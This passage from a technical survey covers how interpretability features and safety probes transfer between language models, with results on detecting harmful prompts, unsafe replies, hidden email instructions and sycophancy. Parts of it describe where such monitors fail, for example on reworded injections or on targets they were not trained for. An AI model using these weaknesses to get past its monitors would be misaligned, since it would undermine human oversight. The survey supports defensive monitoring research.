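By this rule, two dictionaries for Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of their features. Many of the unshared features had clear interpretations, so they were not simply noise. Among nine dictionaries for Pythia-160M, about 35% of the features in each appeared in none of the other eight.

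Two later studies used a looser rule, under which a feature matches if some decoder direction in the other dictionary has a similarity of at least 0.7. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 dictionaries on GPT-2. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, compared dictionaries for ten models, the largest being Llama-3.1-70B.

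| Study | Model | Features per dictionary | Share found again with another seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B | about 131,000 | 30% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M | about 33,000 | 42% |
| Delisle and Tan | Ten models, 70M to 70B | 2,048 to 32,768 | 44–68% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2 | 16,384 | about 75% on average |

The studies read different parts of the network and trained their dictionaries for different lengths of time, so the differences between the rows don't show that features are less stable in larger models. Dictionary size also matters. Paulo and Belrose found that on a single model, larger dictionaries shared a smaller proportion of their features.

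The training method also affects stability. On GPT-2, Gerasimov and colleagues found that almost 10% of the features in a standard TopK dictionary reappeared in at most 5% of the other runs. Replacing TopK with the older penalty on feature strengths reduced this share to 0.3%, but also reduced the variance the dictionary explained from 89% to 83%. Longer training lowered the unstable share until it levelled off at around 8%.

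A comparison between a small and a large model therefore needs a same-model baseline. Wang and colleagues, who included one, found an average correlation of 0.74 between Pythia and Mamba, 0.76 between two Pythia models trained from different seeds, and 0.81 between two sets of dictionaries for the same Pythia model. Most of the shortfall from 1 came from the dictionaries, and the change of architecture added very little.

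Suppose 35% of a large model's features have a match in a small model. If two dictionaries for the large model share only 40% of their features, the small model has nearly all the features this method can detect. If they share 90%, the small model lacks many of them. The large model may also need a larger dictionary than the small one, which would lower the expected overlap even if both models encoded the same properties.

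### When a missing feature is not missing information

Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable features together cover much the same part of the activation space in every run. They reproduced the effect with artificial data built from 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. Dictionaries recovered the other 80 almost every time, but each feature in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Each run still captured the plane, but with a different set of directions.

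A linear probe can use any direction in such a region, whether or not the dictionary has a feature for it. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) found a direction in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that makes the model more sycophantic when added to its activations. The closest of 131,072 dictionary features had a cosine similarity of only 0.38 with this direction. The researchers still translated the direction into Qwen3-8B by combining the features nearest to it, and adding the result to Qwen's activations made that model similarly sycophantic. So a detector's direction may transfer even when no single feature matches it.

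The features that look most important can be the least reliable to compare. Delisle and Tan ranked features by how much the model's predictions worsened without them. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the top 50 had no counterpart in a dictionary trained from another seed. The cause was a few extremely large activation values, which put most of the variance along a single direction. Each dictionary rebuilt that direction from a different small set of features, and removing any one of them disrupted the reconstruction. When Delisle and Tan removed that direction before training the dictionaries, the share of top features that recurred rose to between 73% and 99.5% in the affected models.

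This seems to conflict with Gerasimov and colleagues' finding that stable features carry most of the information that matters for prediction. But the artefacts that Delisle and Tan describe make up only about 1% of features. Across the whole dictionary, Delisle and Tan also found that more important features were slightly more likely to recur.

The same outsized direction can inflate explained-variance scores. One dictionary for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of total variance but missed a third of the variance outside that direction. Ognev and colleagues read their four models at layers without such extreme values, so their 96.6% figure avoids this problem.

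### Features found only in the larger model

Larger models yield more features. *ScopeSAE* (2026) reports 433 interpretable features for Qwen2.5-0.5B and 14,022 for Llama-3.1-8B. However, the two models come from different families, and the method allows more features to be active at once in a wider model. The count also doesn't show how many of the 14,022 are absent from the smaller model, since some could be finer subdivisions of properties it also encodes.

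Jiralerspong and Bricken searched directly for features that one model has and another lacks, using a *crosscoder*, a single dictionary that reconstructs the activations of both models. Training an ordinary crosscoder favours shared features because they reduce the error for both models. Their version reserves some features for each model, which can only be used to reconstruct that model's activations.

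Researchers who compared GPT-OSS-20B with an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model found a feature exclusive to the larger model that controls its refusal to reproduce copyrighted text. Strengthening or weakening the feature turned the refusals on or off. This is good evidence that the models really differ, but the difference probably isn't due to size. The models come from different companies, and the refusal more likely reflects how OpenAI trained its model. The same method also revealed exclusive features when applied to two 8-billion-parameter models, including one for American exceptionalism in Llama and one for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party in Qwen.

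Reserving features in advance also puts some in the exclusive set whether or not the models differ. On artificial data with known answers, this version of the crosscoder found more of the truly exclusive features than the ordinary one, but it usually produced more false positives too.

Small samples also make some shared features look specific to one model. Ognev and colleagues sorted their features by which models used them on 20,000 tokens, then again on 100,000. Of the features that had seemed specific to one model, only 22% still did in the larger sample, 36% turned out to be shared, and the rest fell below the threshold for regular use. Of the features that all four models had used in the smaller sample, 92% were still used by all four in the larger one.

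A clean test of size would train several dictionaries, each from a different random seed, on each of two models from one family. It would then select the larger model's features that recur across seeds but have no match in the smaller model, and check whether a linear probe on the smaller model could still detect the inputs that activate them. None of the studies above does all of this, so they do not show that any particular feature exists only because a model is larger.

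## How can a probe trained on a small model be made to work on a large one?

You can't copy a probe directly from a small model to a large one, because models differ in width, depth and coordinate axes. The difference in axes is enough to make a copied probe fail, even when width and depth match. Training starts from different random weights, and nothing in it pushes two models to put the same property on the same axis. Bakker and Louizos copied probes between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, which both have 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per vector. The copied probes averaged an AUROC of 0.480 on trivia questions and 0.497 on detecting unsafe replies, which is no better than guessing. Individual trivia results ranged from 0.20 to 0.70, so some copied probes ranked most pairs of examples backwards. Probes in a shared coordinate system averaged 0.940 on the same trivia tasks and models, which shows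 that the information was present in the models.

Researchers have three main ways to relate the two sets of coordinates: an affine stitch, a Procrustes rotation and relative representations.

### Stitching two models together

*Model stitching* runs the lower layers of one model, translates the resulting activation, and runs the upper layers of another model on the translation. Chen and colleagues fitted two translations for each pair of models. If x is the small model's activation and y the large model's activation for the same token, then

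up(x) = U x + u

down(y) = D y + d

where U and D are matrices and u and d are constant vectors. A map of this form, a matrix followed by a constant shift, is called *affine*. The matrices don't have to be square, so the two models can differ in width.

Training adjusts both maps together to make this sum small:

‖up(x) − y‖² + ‖down(y) − x‖² + α‖down(up(x)) − x‖² + α‖up(down(y)) − y‖²

Each term is also divided by the number of coordinates. The first two terms penalize inaccurate translation. The last two form an invertibility penalty, which is smaller when the two maps come closer to undoing each other. Chen and colleagues tried several values of α and chose 1.

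To use the small model's probe on the large model, translate the large model's activation down and apply the probe to the result:

w·(D y + d) + b = (Dᵀw)·y + (w·d + b)

The right-hand side is an ordinary linear probe on the large model, with weights Dᵀw. These weights need to be computed only once, and each new input then takes a single dot product. On eight classification datasets, probes translated this way from Pythia-70M were on average about as accurate as probes trained directly on Pythia-160M.

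Chen and colleagues also measured how well a stitched model predicts text. The table gives next-token loss, where lower is better. "Up" means the small model's lower layers feed the large model's upper layers, and "down" means the reverse. In a round trip, an activation is mapped into the other model's space and back before its own model finishes the computation.

| Pair | Small alone | Large alone | Up | Down | Round trip from small | Round trip from large |
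|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M and 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 4.21 | 3.62 | 3.29 |
| GPT-2 Small and Medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 | 3.07 | 2.81 |
| Gemma-2-2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 | 2.53 | 2.66 |

Mapping activations up from the small model to the large one raises the loss by 27%, 11% and 39% in the three pairs, compared with the model that finishes the computation, while mapping down raises it by 17%, 9% and 8%. Chen and colleagues attribute this pattern to the weaker model, which limits the stitched one. The large model's upper layers may rely on information that the small model never computed, and no linear map can supply it. When mapping up with GPT-2, the stitched model's loss is 3.08, almost the same as the small model's 3.07, so the large model's upper layers did not improve on the small model.

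Round trips are asymmetric in the same way. A round trip from the small model loses less than 1%, while one from the large model loses 1.4% to 13% because the activation has to pass through the small model's narrower space.

A transferred probe uses only the down map, which does less damage than the up map. The map also has to preserve much less information for a probe than for text prediction, because a probe depends on one direction in the activations and a model's upper layers depend on many. A high stitched loss is therefore weak evidence that probes will fail to transfer.

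### Rotating one model's coordinates into the other's

An *orthogonal Procrustes* map can only rotate or reflect, so it preserves lengths and angles, whereas an affine map can stretch some directions and flatten others. The method was popular in machine translation before language models. According to *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026), early systems used a small dictionary to learn an unrestricted linear map between the word vectors of two languages, and later ones restricted the map to rotations. *Edeflip* (2025) describes such a system for English and Yoruba, with dictionary entries as the anchors. Aligning two language models doesn't require a dictionary, because both can process the same sentences.

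Alpman and Altun used 600 sentences from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset built on Wikipedia. For each sentence i they recorded one activation from each model, xᵢ in the source and yᵢ in the target, and subtracted each model's average. For models of equal width, the task is to find the matrix R that minimises

Σᵢ ‖R xᵢ − yᵢ‖², subject to RᵀR = I

The condition RᵀR = I is what restricts R to rotations and reflections. The solution takes two steps and no gradual training:

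M = Σᵢ yᵢxᵢᵀ = P S Qᵀ

R = P Qᵀ

The first line is a singular value decomposition, which splits M into a rotation Qᵀ, a stretch S along perpendicular axes, and another rotation P (either rotation may include a reflection). Dropping the stretch leaves R, and the transferred probe has weights R w.

Take a source and a target with two numbers per activation, and four anchor sentences.

| Anchor | Source | Target |
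|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 0) | (0, 2) |
| 2 | (−2, 0) | (0, −2) |
| 3 | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) |
| 4 | (0, −1) | (1, 0) |

Both columns already average zero. The entry of M in row i and column j is the sum, over the anchors, of the target's i-th number times the source's j-th number. The top right entry is (−1)×1 + 1×(−1) = −2, the bottom left entry is 2×2 + (−2)×(−2) = 8, and the others are 0. So M has rows (0, −2) and (8, 0). Its stretch factors are 8 and 2, and replacing both with 1 gives R, with rows (0, −1) and (1, 0). R is a quarter turn that sends (2, 0) to (0, 2), which matches the first anchor.

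If the source's probe is the one from the opening section, with w = (2, −1) and b = −1, the transferred weights are R w = (1, 2). A new email with a hidden instruction has the activation (−1, 3) in the target, so its score is 1×(−1) + 2×3 − 1 = 4. An ordinary email at (−2, 1) scores 1×(−2) + 2×1 − 1 = −1. These are the same scores the two emails received in the source.

*The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* lists equal width as a requirement of Procrustes alignment. Alpman and Altun avoid this requirement by using a non-square R that preserves lengths and angles only within the space the anchors span. 600 centred anchors span at most 599 dimensions, and the transfer loses any part of the probe outside that space.

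### Describing an input by its angles to anchors

*Relative representations* avoid fitting a map altogether. They replace an activation h with its angles to the activations of k anchors:

r(h) = (θ(h, a₁), …, θ(h, aₖ))

θ(h, a) = arccos( h·a / (‖h‖ ‖a‖) )

This description has k numbers regardless of the model's width, and rotating all of the model's activations together doesn't change it. The developer trains the probe on the small model's angles, then applies it unchanged to the large model's angles.

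In the two-number example, the email with the hidden instruction is at (3, 1) in the source and (−1, 3) in the target, but its angles to the four anchors are about 18°, 162°, 72° and 108° in both. The ordinary email's angles are also the same in both, at about 63°, 117°, 27° and 153°.

Bakker and Louizos avoided having to match layers by joining the activations from all layers into one long vector before computing the angles. For Llama-3.1-8B, that vector has 32 × 4,096 = 131,072 numbers, but the probe receives only k numbers after the conversion to angles. They used 300 anchors for trivia and mathematics and 600 for safety, all drawn from the probe's own training data. On trivia, varying the number of anchors from 100 to 400 made little difference.

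Probes can still transfer when most anchors are matched incorrectly. In one experiment, Bakker and Louizos hid which anchors matched between the two models, and an algorithm tried to recover the pairs using only the distances among anchors. It got 20.7% of the 600 pairs right, compared with 0.16% by chance. Safety probes transferred using the recovered pairs had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.832 with the true pairs and 0.548 with random ones. One explanation is that wrongly matched anchors are often similar texts. The algorithm recovered a much larger share of pairs within a model family (21–47%) than between families (5–10%).

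### What each method costs

| | Affine stitch | Procrustes rotation | Relative representations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlabelled text for both models | 180,000 web texts of up to 512 tokens | 600 sentences | 300 or 600 prompts |
| Labels from the target | None | None | None |
| Set-up after recording activations | Gradient training of two maps | One matrix decomposition | Storing the anchors' activations |
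| Work for each new input | One dot product | One dot product | Angles to every anchor, across all layers |

The stitch takes the most compute to set up, partly because it has to translate every token in a prompt, not only the last one. Even so, training it for the Pythia pair took about 1.4 × 10¹⁵ operations, between 1% and 2% of what Chen and colleagues needed to train a sparse autoencoder on either model.

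Relative representations need almost no set-up but take more time and memory to run than a rotated probe. Alpman and Altun found that the all-layer version took 6.9 milliseconds per prompt on a CPU and used 148 MB of stored anchors, while a rotated probe took about a thousandth of a millisecond and 7 KB. Both methods use little time and memory compared with running the language model itself, so accuracy probably matters more.

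Alpman and Altun found that rotation was clearly more accurate than all-layer relative representations. Across 30 ordered pairs of models and four tasks, its AUROC was higher by 0.11 with logistic probes and by 0.19 with mean-shift probes. But they used SQuAD sentences as anchors for both methods, whereas Bakker and Louizos had designed the all-layer method to use anchors from the task itself. The comparison may therefore understate how well relative representations can perform.

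The choice of anchor texts also affects how well rotation works. Alpman and Altun replaced the 600 SQuAD sentences with a mixture of prose, code, dialogue and text in ten languages other than English. On a test where the injected instructions were worded differently from the training examples, this raised a logistic probe's AUROC from 0.835 to 0.944. Using 5,000 SQuAD sentences raised it only to 0.913. On the four main tasks, the mixture made almost no difference, but unlabelled prompts resembling the test data raised the average by about 0.02.

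### Why a closer fit can transfer worse

Alpman and Altun tested whether the map that translates the anchors most accurately is the best choice. They compared the rotation with more flexible maps, fitted on up to 20,000 sentences. Ridge regression is an unrestricted linear map with a penalty on large weights, and kernel ridge regression is a nonlinear version of it. In the table, fit is the average cosine similarity between translated and true activations on sentences not used for fitting. Transfer is the average AUROC of mean-shift probes on the four tasks. The last column compares the direction of the transferred probe with that of the target's self-probe.

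| Map | Fit, 20,000 anchors | Transfer, 600 anchors | Transfer, 20,000 anchors | Cosine with self-probe, 20,000 anchors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Procrustes rotation | 0.65 | 0.882 | 0.891 | 0.43 |
| Ridge regression | 0.80 | 0.867 | 0.870 | 0.09 |
| Rotation plus neural network | 0.77 | 0.868 | 0.868 | 0.13 |
| Neural network alone | 0.79 | 0.842 | 0.849 | 0.07 |
| Kernel ridge regression | 0.81 | 0.856 | 0.875 | 0.14 |

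The rotation transfers best even though it fits worst. Having too few anchor sentences can't explain this, because using 33 times as many didn't change the top of the ranking.

A flexible map shrinks the directions it cannot predict well, because when the target's activations only partly predict the source's value along a direction, the guess with the smallest squared error stays close to the average. These are usually the directions along which the anchors vary little. Shrinking them barely worsens the fit, since a quarter of the directions carried 97.3% of the variance in the SQuAD sentences. But 20% of the self-probe's squared weight for TruthfulQA, and 40% for MATH-500, lay outside that quarter. Alpman and Altun found that ridge regression kept 88% of the size of the strongest quarter of directions and only 12% of the weakest. A rotation does not shrink some directions within the anchors'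 span more than others.

The two-number example shows how this can reverse a ranking. Suppose a map from the target back to the source preserves 88% of the first coordinate and 12% of the second. The email with the hidden instruction should map to (3, 1) but maps to (2.64, 0.12), which changes its score from 4 to 4.16. An ordinary email that should map to (4, 4) maps to (3.52, 0.48), which raises its score from 3 to 5.56. The probe now ranks the ordinary email as more suspicious because the map removed most of the second coordinate, which held the evidence against suspicion.

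Part of the gap in fit is simply a difference in scale. A rotation cannot change the scale of activations, so its squared error is high whenever one model's activations are larger than the other's. Adding a single scaling factor closed 41–45% of the gap in explained variance. It left every AUROC the same, because multiplying all scores by a positive number does not change their order.

*Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) found the same trade-off when mapping activations between language models trained on different languages. Affine maps had a lower squared error than rotations (0.439 versus 0.689), but rotations were better at retrieving the matching sentence in the other language, with 88.7% accuracy compared with 0.2% with no map. Bakker and Louizos also found that the similarity of two models' geometry is a poor predictor of how well safety probes transfer between them.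 Across 90 combinations of model pair, dataset and random seed, agreement between the two models' anchor distances had a correlation of only 0.15 with the transferred probes' AUROC, and the 95% interval included zero.

These results fit the two conditions from Chlenski and colleagues described earlier. Anchor fit measures a map's average accuracy, but a map that is accurate on average can still be badly wrong along the one direction a probe uses.

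An affine map may still be a good choice if it is trained with an invertibility penalty, as in the stitch, because the penalty should discourage shrinkage. If one map shrinks a direction to an eighth of its size, the map back must enlarge it eightfold to restore it, which would usually worsen that second map's own fit. Alpman and Altun did not include a stitch with this penalty in their comparison, so it's unclear whether it would match the rotation.

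### Why a difference of means travels better

The choice of probe mattered more than the choice between most of the maps. Across the 30 pairs, transferred mean-shift probes averaged an AUROC 0.054 higher than transferred logistic probes, even though Alpman and Altun had tuned the logistic probes by cross-validation on the source model.

To find out why, they built a family of probes that runs from one extreme to the other:

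w(γ) = Σ(γ)⁻¹ (μ₁ − μ₀)

Σ(γ) = (1 − γ) Σ + γ s I

μ₁ and μ₀ are the average activations of the positive and negative examples. Σ is the covariance of activations within each class, s is their average variance per coordinate, and I is the identity matrix. When γ = 1, the probe is the plain difference of means. When γ is near 0, it divides the difference along each direction by the variance in that direction, which is roughly what a lightly penalised logistic regression does.

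If the two classes differ by 1 along each of two directions, with a variance of 4 in the first and 0.25 in the second, the mean-shift probe has weights (1, 1) and the probe at γ = 0 has weights (0.25, 4). The second probe therefore gives the low-variance direction 16 times the weight of the other. This is sensible in the source model, where the classes overlap less along that direction, but it is risky after transfer because low-variance directions correspond less well between models. Alpman and Altun tested 120 combinations of model pair and task, and in every one, directions with more variance were better aligned.

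Raising γ from 0.001 to 1 improved transfer on all four tasks, most of all on TruthfulQA, where AUROC rose from 0.602 to 0.824. On that task, the final increase from γ = 0.9 to γ = 1 lowered the self-probe's AUROC from 0.932 to 0.873 but raised the transferred probe's from 0.813 to 0.824. Because tuning on the source model selects the probe that works best there, it tends to choose one that relies too much on quiet directions.

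This is compatible with the finding that shrinking low-variance directions harmed the maps, because a mean-shift probe doesn't remove those directions. It weights them in proportion to the difference between the classes, whereas logistic regression inflates them and ridge regression nearly erases them. Another test supports this reading. Rescaling all directions to similar variance before fitting the rotation, which gives the low-variance ones more influence on the map, improved the fit from 0.60 to 0.68 with 600 anchors but lowered the average transfer AUROC from 0.88 to 0.85.

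Alpman and Altun started with a different hypothesis, which they later dropped. They suspected that logistic probes fail because they put weight outside the main directions that the 600 anchors cover, where there is no data to fit the map. If so, probes with more of their weight in those directions should keep more of their accuracy, but the correlation was only 0.01, below the minimum of 0.50 they had set in advance. Restricting the probes to those directions raised AUROC by 0.066 on TruthfulQA but lowered it by 0.091 on XSTest and 0.121 on MATH-500.

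If noisy estimates were the only reason logistic probes did worse, their disadvantage should also have shrunk with more training data, but it did not shrink reliably on any of the four tasks. On XSTest it grew from 0.034 with 50 examples to 0.064 with 200. Noise does contribute, since two probes trained at γ = 0.3 on separate halves of the same data had a cosine similarity of only 0.08 to 0.18. But more data can also make a probe more specific to its source. On TruthfulQA, with γ fixed at 0.1, going from 30 to 300 examples raised the self-probe's AUROC from 0.83 to 0.89 but lowered the transferred probe's from 0.72 to 0.62.

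No single explanation covers all the tasks. Alpman and Altun corrected for noise and for the anchors' limited span, and found that shrinkage towards the mean-shift probe brought the models' probe directions closer together on TruthfulQA. On a test of harmful prompts, it did the same for the first 12 pairs of models but moved the directions further apart for the 18 pairs they added later. A transferred probe also doesn't have to point the same way as the self-probe. On MATH-500, the transferred probe did almost as well as the self-probe, although their cosine similarity was only about 0.13.

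Mean-shift probes also did worse than logistic probes in one comparison, the injection test with unfamiliar wording. They scored 0.781 against 0.835, and the gap was about the same with the mixed anchors (0.887 against 0.944). Anyone who expects attackers to use different wording from the training examples has reason to test both kinds of probe.

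## How much detection accuracy survives a change of model?

Bakker and Louizos found that a probe moved between open models keeps, on average, 85% to 99% of the self-probe's advantage over guessing, depending on the task. They used relative representations, which describe an input by its angles to anchor texts. For multiple-choice questions and unsafe replies, they used six models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. Several of those models solved too few mathematics problems, so the mathematics test used four models of 4 to 12 billion parameters. Each model was the target in turn, and the others supplied the probes.

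### Accuracy by task

| The probe predicts | Kind of label | Self-probe AUROC | Transferred AUROC | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which option the target will choose | Behaviour | 0.998 | 0.994 | 99.1% |
| Which option is correct | Input | 0.937 | 0.896 | 90.7% |
| Whether the target's reply is unsafe | Behaviour | 0.912 | 0.850 | 85.0% |
| Whether the target's mathematical solution will be right | Correctness | 0.818 | 0.780 | 88.1% |

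The mathematics probe uses the first 128 tokens of a solution to predict whether the final answer will be right. The probe for unsafe replies is given the reply itself, so its score measures how well it recognises unsafe text, not whether it can predict such text from the prompt.

The 90.7% for correct options is an average of very different results. On MMLU (exam questions) and SciQ (science questions), transferred probes kept about 99% or more of the self-probe's advantage. On TruthfulQA, they kept 79% when each question had four options and 59% when it had two.

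Retention also depends on the choice of self-probe. The self-probes in the table use angles to anchors, as the transferred probes do. An ordinary probe on a single layer's activations does better on BeaverTails (0.965), which lowers retention there from 81% to 78%. On the mathematics problems, it reaches only 0.779, no better than the transferred probe.

Losses are larger when measured as recall at a fixed false-alarm rate of 10%, as with the unsafe replies discussed earlier. In mathematics, the share of correct solutions that the probe identified fell from 49.1% to 38.7%. On both tasks, the transferred probes caught 20% to 23% fewer positives than the self-probes, although their AUROCs were only 0.04 to 0.09 lower. On two-option TruthfulQA, transferred probes had a recall of 34.0%. Probes that predict which option the target will choose lost much less, with recall of at least 95.4% on all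 three sets of two-option questions.

### From a 1B model to a 70B model

Bakker and Louizos tested their largest size gap with Llama models of 1, 8 and 70 billion parameters. They trained probes to predict which of two options, shown in random order, was the right answer to an MMLU question. The table gives AUROCs averaged over several training-set sizes and numbers of anchors.

| Probe trained on | Reads the 1B model | Reads the 8B model | Reads the 70B model |
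|---|---|---|---|
| 1B model | 0.682 | 0.865 | 0.948 |
| 8B model | 0.512 | 0.873 | 0.953 |
| 70B model | 0.505 | 0.760 | 0.960 |

The probe trained on the 1B model scores 0.948 on the 70B model, compared with 0.960 for the 70B model's self-probe, a retention of 97%. Yet the same probe scores only 0.682 on the 1B model.

A probe can do better on a new model than on its own because it is trained on the correct answers rather than the 1B model's answers. The 1B model often can't answer the questions correctly, so its activations differ only slightly depending on whether the first or second option is right. Hundreds of training questions are probably enough to find the right direction from this slight difference. The 70B model can answer many more of the questions correctly, so its activations separate far more clearly along that direction. If the scores in each group follow a bell curve, an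 AUROC of 0.682 means that the group averages are about 0.7 standard deviations apart, and 0.948 means about 2.3.

The extra accuracy therefore comes from the 70B model's knowledge, which the probe can access only if the 70B model processes the question. This is evidence for probe transfer but not for proxy reading, which would use only the 1B model's activations. The AUROC on those activations is 0.682, an advantage over guessing that is 40% as large as the 70B self-probe's.

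Probes transferred much worse from large models to small ones. Those trained on the 8B and 70B models performed at chance on the 1B model, although a probe trained on the 1B model itself did better. Bakker and Louizos suggest that the larger models' probes rely on finer distinctions that the 1B model lacks or encodes differently. The experiment covers one model family and one input label. Their tests on unsafe replies and mathematics did not include a 70B model, so it's unclear whether behaviour and correctness labels transfer as well as the input label across such a large difference in model size.

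### Where transfer fails

Transfer can fail completely even when the target's activations contain the information. On GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, the transferred mathematics probe had an AUROC of 0.524, while a self-probe reached 0.787. Doubling the training data from 1,000 to 2,000 problems left the result at chance, so a lack of data doesn't explain the failure. GPT-OSS isn't generally incompatible with the source models either, because probes for the correct multiple-choice option reached 0.944 on it.

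Bakker and Louizos point out that GPT-OSS is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only some of the network's parts, but they could not separate the effect of this from the effects of other differences in design and training. Another untested possibility is that GPT-OSS writes out its reasoning before the solution, so its first 128 tokens may be a different kind of text.

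On two-option TruthfulQA, most of the loss came from one target, Llama-3.2-3B. Its self-probe worked well, but probes from the other five models averaged 0.464 on it, slightly worse than guessing. All five failed, so choosing a different source could not help, and neither did reading a single layer instead of all of them.

Llama-3.2-3B was also the least accurate model on these questions, answering 55.8% correctly when guessing would get 50%. Across 36 combinations of target and question set, the target's accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.976 with how well probes transferred to it. Part of this correlation must come from the question sets, since an easy set raises both accuracy and transfer. But on TruthfulQA alone, ranking the six models by accuracy gave exactly the same order as ranking them by transfer, and the 1B Llama model also fits the pattern. Low target accuracy is therefore a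 sign that probes may transfer poorly, though measuring it requires grading the target's answers.

Probes for unsafe replies transferred unevenly to newer model families that had played no part in training or selecting them.

| Target | BeaverTails, self-probe | BeaverTails, transferred | Toxic-chat, self-probe | Toxic-chat, transferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.951 | 0.792 | 0.896 | 0.876 |
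| Gemma-3-12B | 0.856 | 0.630 | 0.869 | 0.726 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.852 | 0.575 | 0.731 | 0.669 |

These models gave unsafe replies to 1.0% to 4.8% of BeaverTails prompts, so each 200-prompt test contained about two to ten positives, and the BeaverTails figures are very uncertain. The scarcity of unsafe replies cannot fully explain the differences in transfer, however. OLMo-3 had the fewest unsafe replies and the best transfer, and Gemma-3 and GPT-OSS still did worse than OLMo-3 on Toxic-chat, where about a tenth of replies were unsafe.

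### When the inputs change as well

A company that replaces its model may also face different prompts from those used to train the probe. Bakker and Louizos separated the effects of the two changes, and the change of data usually lowered accuracy more. A self-probe trained and tested on Toxic-chat had an AUROC of 0.875. Training it on BeaverTails instead lowered this to 0.702, and changing the model as well lowered it to 0.651. With the datasets swapped, the figures were 0.949, 0.855 and 0.796.

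The two directions may differ because Toxic-chat's real conversations lie further from the BeaverTails anchors than BeaverTails' examples do from the Toxic-chat anchors. Mixing anchors from both datasets nearly removed the difference between the directions but did not improve AUROC overall.

Rewording the prompt had the opposite effect. When Bakker and Louizos removed the instructions from their multiple-choice prompts, the AUROC of self-probes for the correct option fell by 0.081, while that of the transferred probes changed by only 0.011. The transferred probes then scored higher on average. Self-probes may rely partly on patterns that are specific to one model and prompt style and do not help after transfer. The researchers call this interpretation tentative because they tried only a few prompts.

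### Input labels across 30 pairs of models

Alpman and Altun tested every ordered pair of six models from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama and OLMo families, using rotations and mean-shift probes. All four main tasks have input labels. The last column gives the estimated number of labelled examples from the target that a self-probe would need to reach the same accuracy.

| Task | The probe separates | Transferred AUROC, median | Retention | Equivalent target labels |
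|---|---|---|---|---|
| hh-rlhf | Harmful from harmless requests | 0.978 | 99–99.5% | 19 |
| XSTest | Unsafe prompts from safe ones that look unsafe | 0.966 | 96–99% | 4 or fewer |
| TruthfulQA | True from false statements | 0.806 | 86–87% | 21 |
| MATH-500 | Hard from easy problems | 0.771 | 94–95% | 57 |

The TruthfulQA figure compares a transferred mean-shift probe with a mean-shift self-probe. Compared with a logistic self-probe, which does better on this task, retention in the first 12 pairs was only 74%. The label counts are also rough, since a second calculation gave 28, 6, 13 and 53.

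A task can have both high retention and a low label count when the property is so easy to detect that a handful of examples is enough to train a probe, as on XSTest. Transfer saves the most labelling on tasks like MATH-500, where a self-probe needs more examples, but even the self-probe is mediocre on those tasks.

The six models have between about 4 and 12 billion parameters, so no target is much more than three times the size of its source. These results show that input labels transfer well between families of similar size. The Llama experiment is better evidence for a much larger target, although it covers only one family. Retention was lower on sycophancy, a behaviour label.

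### Choosing or combining source models

For someone who has labelled data for several source models, family and size are weak guides to which probe to use. In Bakker and Louizos's tests on unsafe replies, probes from the target's own family averaged 0.849 and those from other families 0.808, while similarity in size made no difference. Individual sources differed much more. Probes trained on Mistral-7B averaged 0.664 on the other models, and probes trained on Qwen2.5-7B averaged 0.876.

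Bakker and Louizos choose a source model by testing each source's probe on the other sources, for which labels already exist, so they don't need labels from the target. Suppose the sources are A, B and C. If A's probe scores 0.90 on B and 0.80 on C, its average is 0.85. If B's probe averages 0.82 and C's averages 0.65, they would choose A's.

The transferred AUROCs in the first table include this selection step. Compared with the average source, it raised AUROC from 0.811 to 0.864 on BeaverTails, from 0.816 to 0.836 on Toxic-chat and from 0.752 to 0.780 in mathematics. Choosing between just two sources gave nearly all of the BeaverTails gain, probably because the main benefit is avoiding a bad source such as Mistral. The rule can't help when every source fails on the target, as on Llama-3.2-3B.

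Alpman and Altun combine the sources instead. They rotate each source's mean-shift probe into the target's coordinates, scale it to length 1 and take the average:

w(target) = average over sources s of R(s) w(s) / ‖R(s) w(s)‖

Each rotated probe combines a direction the models share with an error specific to its source. Averaging the probes keeps the shared direction and partly cancels the errors.

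When all the sources came from other families, averaging improved on the typical single source by 0.006 on XSTest, 0.018 on TruthfulQA and 0.012 on MATH-500. Where the self-probe had been ahead, averaging closed 38–46% of the gap. On hh-rlhf there was almost no gap. A second source family added between 0.003 and 0.011, and a third at most 0.004, so two families give most of the benefit.

Averaging also scored within 0.011 of the best single source chosen in hindsight on every task, and matched it on two. A better rule for selecting a source could therefore add little for these input labels. Alpman and Altun did not test averaging on unsafe replies, where one very bad source might lower the average.

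### Setting the threshold

A transferred probe needs a new threshold, because the same input can score higher or lower on the target than on the source. The operator can set one without harmful examples by running a sample of harmless prompts from the deployment through the target and placing the threshold so that 5% of the scores lie above it.

To test this, Alpman and Altun split XSTest's 250 safe prompts in half 100 times. Each time, they set the threshold on one half and measured false alarms on the other.

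| Intended false-alarm rate | Actual rate, median | Actual rate, 95th percentile | Unsafe prompts caught, median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.3% | 4.5% | 69.9% |
| 5% | 5.0% | 10.2% | 81.1% |
| 10% | 9.9% | 17.1% | 89.5% |

Even random scores would give about 5% false alarms at the 5% setting, because both halves come from the same set of prompts. The median rates are therefore no evidence that the probe works. Recall distinguishes a good probe from a bad one. At the 5% setting, mean-shift probes caught between 78% and 85% of unsafe prompts in the middle half of model pairs, while logistic probes caught between 29% and 63%.

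The sample also has to be large enough. With 125 prompts, the actual rate was sometimes double the intended one. With so few prompts, a 1% threshold depends on the one or two highest scores, so an operator who needs a limit that strict should probably collect thousands of harmless prompts.

### What model updates do to a probe

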